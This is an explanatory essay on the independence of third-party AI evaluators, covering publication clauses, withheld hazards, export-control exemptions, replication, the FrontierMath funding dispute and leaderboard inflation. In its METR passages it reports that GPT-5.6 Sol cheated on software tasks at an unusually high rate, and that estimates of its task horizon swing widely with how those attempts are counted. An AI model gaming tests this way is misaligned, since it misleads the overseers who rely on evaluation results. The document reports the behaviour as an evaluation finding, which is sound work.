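A team testing a model's knowledge of pathogens shouldn't publish the model's best answers, whoever owns the model, because criminals could use them. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for openness with this kind of exception. In UK AISI's summary of that position, evaluators should clearly state a test's purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure" of datasets related to weapons or hacking and of ways around safeguards.

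Researchers worry that a company could call information hazardous when it is merely embarrassing. Evaluators could also misuse the label, withholding badly written test questions so that nobody can criticise them. There is no agreed rule for what should be withheld. Participants at a meeting described by UK AISI noted a tension between being open about methods and making dangerous capabilities harder to reproduce, and they left open what evaluators should share. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has since issued guidance on best practice for third-party evaluators.

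A team that tests a model for biosecurity risks can leave out the dangerous material and still publish how many questions it asked, how often the model refused, how often the answers were right, and the instructions it gave to the people who graded them. An outside biosecurity expert should decide what else to withhold, because the developer and the team both have something to gain from secrecy.

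### Suppressing an unwelcome finding

A company's best argument for blocking a finding is that it may be wrong. If a faulty connection cut off half the model's answers, evaluators might report that the model was incompetent, and customers might believe them. The company is well placed to notice this kind of mistake.

That is a good reason to let the company comment on a paper, but not to let it block publication. Suppose ten teams test a model and four find a serious problem. If the company blocks those four papers, readers will see only the six reassuring reports and get a false picture of the model, even though each report is accurate.

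Under its contract with METR, OpenAI could block any conclusion about risk in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI could still legally block conclusions, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

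Companies have let METR publish some unflattering results. The same GPT-5.6 report stated that METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026). These cases are good evidence that companies tolerate criticism, though a finding that stopped a release would be a harder test, and neither of these appears to have done so.

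An evaluator may also soften its findings without being asked, under pressure that no contract clause can remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on strong relationships with them.

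A finding can also stay private because nobody has a duty to report it. When Scale AI became an independent evaluator for the US institute, it said that developers could test with Scale and then "choose whether to share the results" with the government. This might encourage more companies to test, but it would be risky to draw conclusions about the industry from the results they chose to share.

### Wording that separates the four restrictions

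The team could accept the reasonable restrictions without giving the company a veto by dealing with each one separately.

| Purpose | What the contract could say | What the company still couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Protect trade secrets | The company may remove confidential information that it supplied and labelled as confidential | Remove the team's own results, or stop the team from saying where it made cuts |
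| Allow time for repairs | The company has 30 days to review the paper, and may extend this once, by 60 days, to fix a security flaw | Delay the paper by failing to reply |
| Withhold hazards | The team will leave out details that an agreed outside expert considers likely to help someone cause serious harm | Remove overall success rates or a general description of the method |
| Respond to an unwelcome finding | The company may send corrections and publish a reply | Block or change a finding because it is unfavourable |

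The definition of confidential information matters most. Non-disclosure agreements often define it as anything learned through access the company provides, which would include the model's score on the team's questions. The company could then suppress the score by calling it a trade secret. To prevent this, the team should exclude its results and conclusions from the definition and state that these clauses override any general approval clause. Apollo's terms with OpenAI already contain a version of the last row.

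### When does a publication clause affect foreign students?

Export control law gives US universities another reason to read publication clauses closely. As with the consortium's work, the law may require a licence before a foreign student sees certain technical information. Florida International University's guide *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* explains that much university work needs no licence because fundamental research is exempt.

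The main exemption is 15 CFR 734.8, part of the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the regulations, publishes the text as *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The regulations don't cover technology or software that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. Research is "fundamental" if people in the field ordinarily publish and share its results broadly and the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons.

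| Condition on the project | Effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| A sponsor checks only that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information it supplied | Intact |
| Someone reviews the paper only to protect patent rights, causing a temporary delay | Intact |
| A federal agency, or a federally funded research centre such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reviews its own scientists' work under an appropriate system | Intact |
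| The researchers volunteer for US government review | The work qualifies when they release it in line with that review |
| A sponsor can refuse publication, or hold it "pending review" for longer than it needs to find proprietary data | Lost, according to FIU |
| A sponsor limits participation by nationality | Lost, according to FIU |

Government-funded research subject to national-security controls, such as limits on foreign participants, can still qualify for the exemption if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. More generally, results that lost the exemption because of a publication restriction regain it when the restriction ends.

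The exemption covers what the research produces, so it doesn't cover secret technical information that the company gives the team to work with. The permission to check for proprietary information refers to a "sponsor". A developer that provides a model but no money might not count as one, so the university should ask for the contract to describe the developer as a sponsor.

If a project loses the exemption, the university has to work out whether export rules control the particular technology for each foreign student's country. The rules cover some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. Losing the exemption doesn't make the project illegal or mean that every foreign student needs a licence.

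BIS notes that technology can become subject to the regulations once researchers decide to keep it restricted. The biology team wants to leave the model's most dangerous answers out of its paper for safety reasons, and that decision may be enough to remove those answers from the exemption. An answer that only repeats a published article should be safe to share, but one with new technical detail might not be. The university's export office should therefore review the material before a foreign student reads it. In the meantime, the student could work on the scoring program or the harmless questions.

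#### Waiting for collective results

Members of the NIST consortium agreed in 2023 not to publish until the collective results appear. Would a university lose the exemption while it waited?

The university could reasonably argue that its work would still count as fundamental research if it waited for other members to finish before publishing. The definition mentions only restrictions accepted for proprietary or national-security reasons, and this wait is for neither reason. The superseded text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) made a similar distinction for research by companies. To qualify, that research had to be publishable without "delay based on proprietary concerns" or specific national-security controls.

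The current rule requires researchers to be "free to publish" their results "without restriction". Its list of acceptable reviews doesn't include delaying publication to wait for other people's work. The University of California advises that a sponsor's review for patents or proprietary information is harmless if it delays publication only temporarily, but a wait with no fixed end is harder to call temporary.

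On a cautious reading, the exemption applies once the university is free to publish, but it is uncertain whether it applies during the wait. This reading is based on the regulation's wording and isn't settled law, since the regulation doesn't mention collective results. A university with foreign students on the project could ask NIST to set a date by which the wait must end, or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

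### Can anyone repeat a confidential test?

To check the biology team's result, another laboratory would need the same questions, model version and settings, and it might not be able to get any of them.

If an evaluation team keeps its questions secret, a laboratory checking the result has to write its own. If the team reports that the model answered 40% correctly and the laboratory gets 20%, one of them may have made a mistake, or the laboratory's questions may be harder. The laboratory can't test the model again if the developer has withdrawn it. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider it important for outside researchers to keep access to a model after a newer version replaces it.

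Developers sometimes publish scores from a version of a model that they never release. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing time, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. ARC Prize, which runs another benchmark, said that the released model was different from the o3 it had tested in December. Epoch's lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's was false, but it was a better guide to the model customers could buy.

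Researchers can check some parts of an evaluation without the model. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The answer depended mostly on what METR did about cheating:

- about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures
- about 71 hours if it discarded them
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

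METR considered none of these figures robust, but by publishing all three it let readers see how much the result depended on how it treated cheating. A second evaluator with confidential access to the transcripts could also check which attempts METR had counted as cheating.

Publishing every question would make replication easier but would risk contaminating the test. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation offers one compromise. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, NIST publishes the results, but outsiders can't inspect the test data.

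A university could publish part of a test. Suppose its team writes 200 harmless questions about laboratory skills, publishes 100 chosen at random and keeps the rest secret. If a later model gets 70% of the published questions right but only 45% of the secret ones, it probably saw the published ones in training, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. The team could not publish any of its dangerous questions this way, but it could leave them with a government institute or run them in a secure enclave for a second laboratory.

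### FrontierMath: who knew about OpenAI's role?

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain more from one result than from another. That is a reason to check its work carefully, but it isn't evidence that the results are biased.

FrontierMath shows the difference. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it, but the public learned this in stages.

| Date | What became public |
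|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch released the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI's support |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3's score, and Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper |
| January 2025 | A contractor for Epoch complained that mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't been told. Epoch said OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them |
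| Later in January 2025 | Epoch said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive |

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell its contributors.

This was a serious conflict of interest. OpenAI could have trained on the problems, and a mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise, and the difference between the two o3 scores has several other explanations. Holding back 50 solutions was a good remedy because Epoch could then look for bias. A much better score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had would be a reason to investigate.

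### The Leaderboard Illusion: how much does private testing help?

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They studied about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models.

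Meta tested the 27 private versions on the Arena while preparing to release Llama 4. A company that could do this and publish only the best score would benefit from luck as well as quality. If 27 versions are equally good and random variation typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena and got scores 17 points apart.

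"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 models with public weights together received 29.7%. This could matter because a developer can train on the data to learn what voters like. In one experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, by up to 112%.

The Arena's operators replied that they had announced their policy on pre-release testing a year earlier, and that the testing was open to any developer. They saw nothing unfair in a company testing several versions and releasing the one that people preferred. They also called the paper's simulations flawed, and pointed out that the 112% improvement was measured on ArenaHard, which relies on an AI judge, and not on the Arena itself.

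The reply weakens the 112% figure, but choosing the best of many noisy scores still inflates the published score, even if everyone follows the rules. The size of the effect is uncertain, because some of the 27 versions were presumably better than others, and new votes after release would gradually correct a lucky score. The operators could have settled much of the argument by publishing how many versions each company had tested.

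Both sides had a conflict of interest. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, while the Arena needs large developers to keep supplying it with popular models. Readers can't judge who was right from these conflicts. The scores of the identical models are more useful, because they would be just as informative if a neutral group had collected them.

### Does company funding change the findings?

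Companies also pay for academic safety research, directly or through shared funds. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business joined the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI, and OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to it in February 2026. Such grants give some academics a financial link to companies they may later criticise, but there is little direct evidence on whether the money has changed anyone's conclusions.

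The evidence is better in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Standard checks of the studies' quality didn't explain the difference. AI safety research may not follow the same pattern, since anyone can repeat a test on a public model much more cheaply than a clinical trial. But the medical evidence is a good reason to look for a similar effect, for example by comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same models.

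An evaluator can refuse company money and still depend on companies. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need developers' money. But it accepts large amounts of free model use and needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation as either a partnership or done without company involvement, as with its tests of DeepSeek's public models. Readers can therefore check whether METR is noticeably more lenient with its partners.

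The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, writes that outside assessments may "confirm or build confidence in safety claims". Assessments can only do that if the assessor was free to reach the opposite conclusion and publish it.

### What would make evaluators more independent?

The easiest remedy is to disclose the terms. An evaluator's report should state who paid, what the company saw in advance, what it could block, how many versions it tested and what the evaluator left out. This would have prevented most of the trouble over FrontierMath, where contributors objected to the secrecy as well as the funding. Disclosure would do less for an evaluator that avoids harsh criticism because it wants to be invited back, since telling readers about that pressure doesn't remove it.

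A common standard would make it easier for evaluators to ask for good terms. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation claims to measure. Charnock and colleagues think such standards could save time in negotiations, but note that AEF-1 doesn't explain in detail which kinds of access are necessary and when. A small university team could point to AEF-1 when a company offered poor terms, but because the standard is voluntary, the company could still look for a less demanding evaluator.

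To prevent that kind of shopping around, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They would also create a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects the accounting firms that audit US public companies. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they have an interest in its proposals. They list those affiliations on the first page, and accounting is a reasonable example regardless of who recommends it.

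If frontier companies paid into a common fund, an evaluator that criticised one of them would be less likely to lose its income. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes such a fund, called the AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. But the forum belongs to the developers, and together they might still prefer lenient evaluators. The fund would need independent trustees to choose the evaluators, and contributions that a company couldn't cut after a bad report. Even with these safeguards, the fund wouldn't give evaluators access to unreleased models.

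For evaluators like METR, which already refuse company money, it would help more if someone other than the developer decided who gets access. A regulator could do this, much as national regulators vet researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act. The developer could object on security grounds but couldn't turn away a qualified team because of the team's last paper. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge those objections, and it might have interests of its own, such as protecting a national industry.

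Companies could try a version of this without a new law. A developer could agree to accept evaluators from an approved list for two years, with an outside body choosing one at random for each major model. If the developer withdrew, the outside body would announce it. The biology team could then publish an unwelcome result without reducing its chance of testing the next model.
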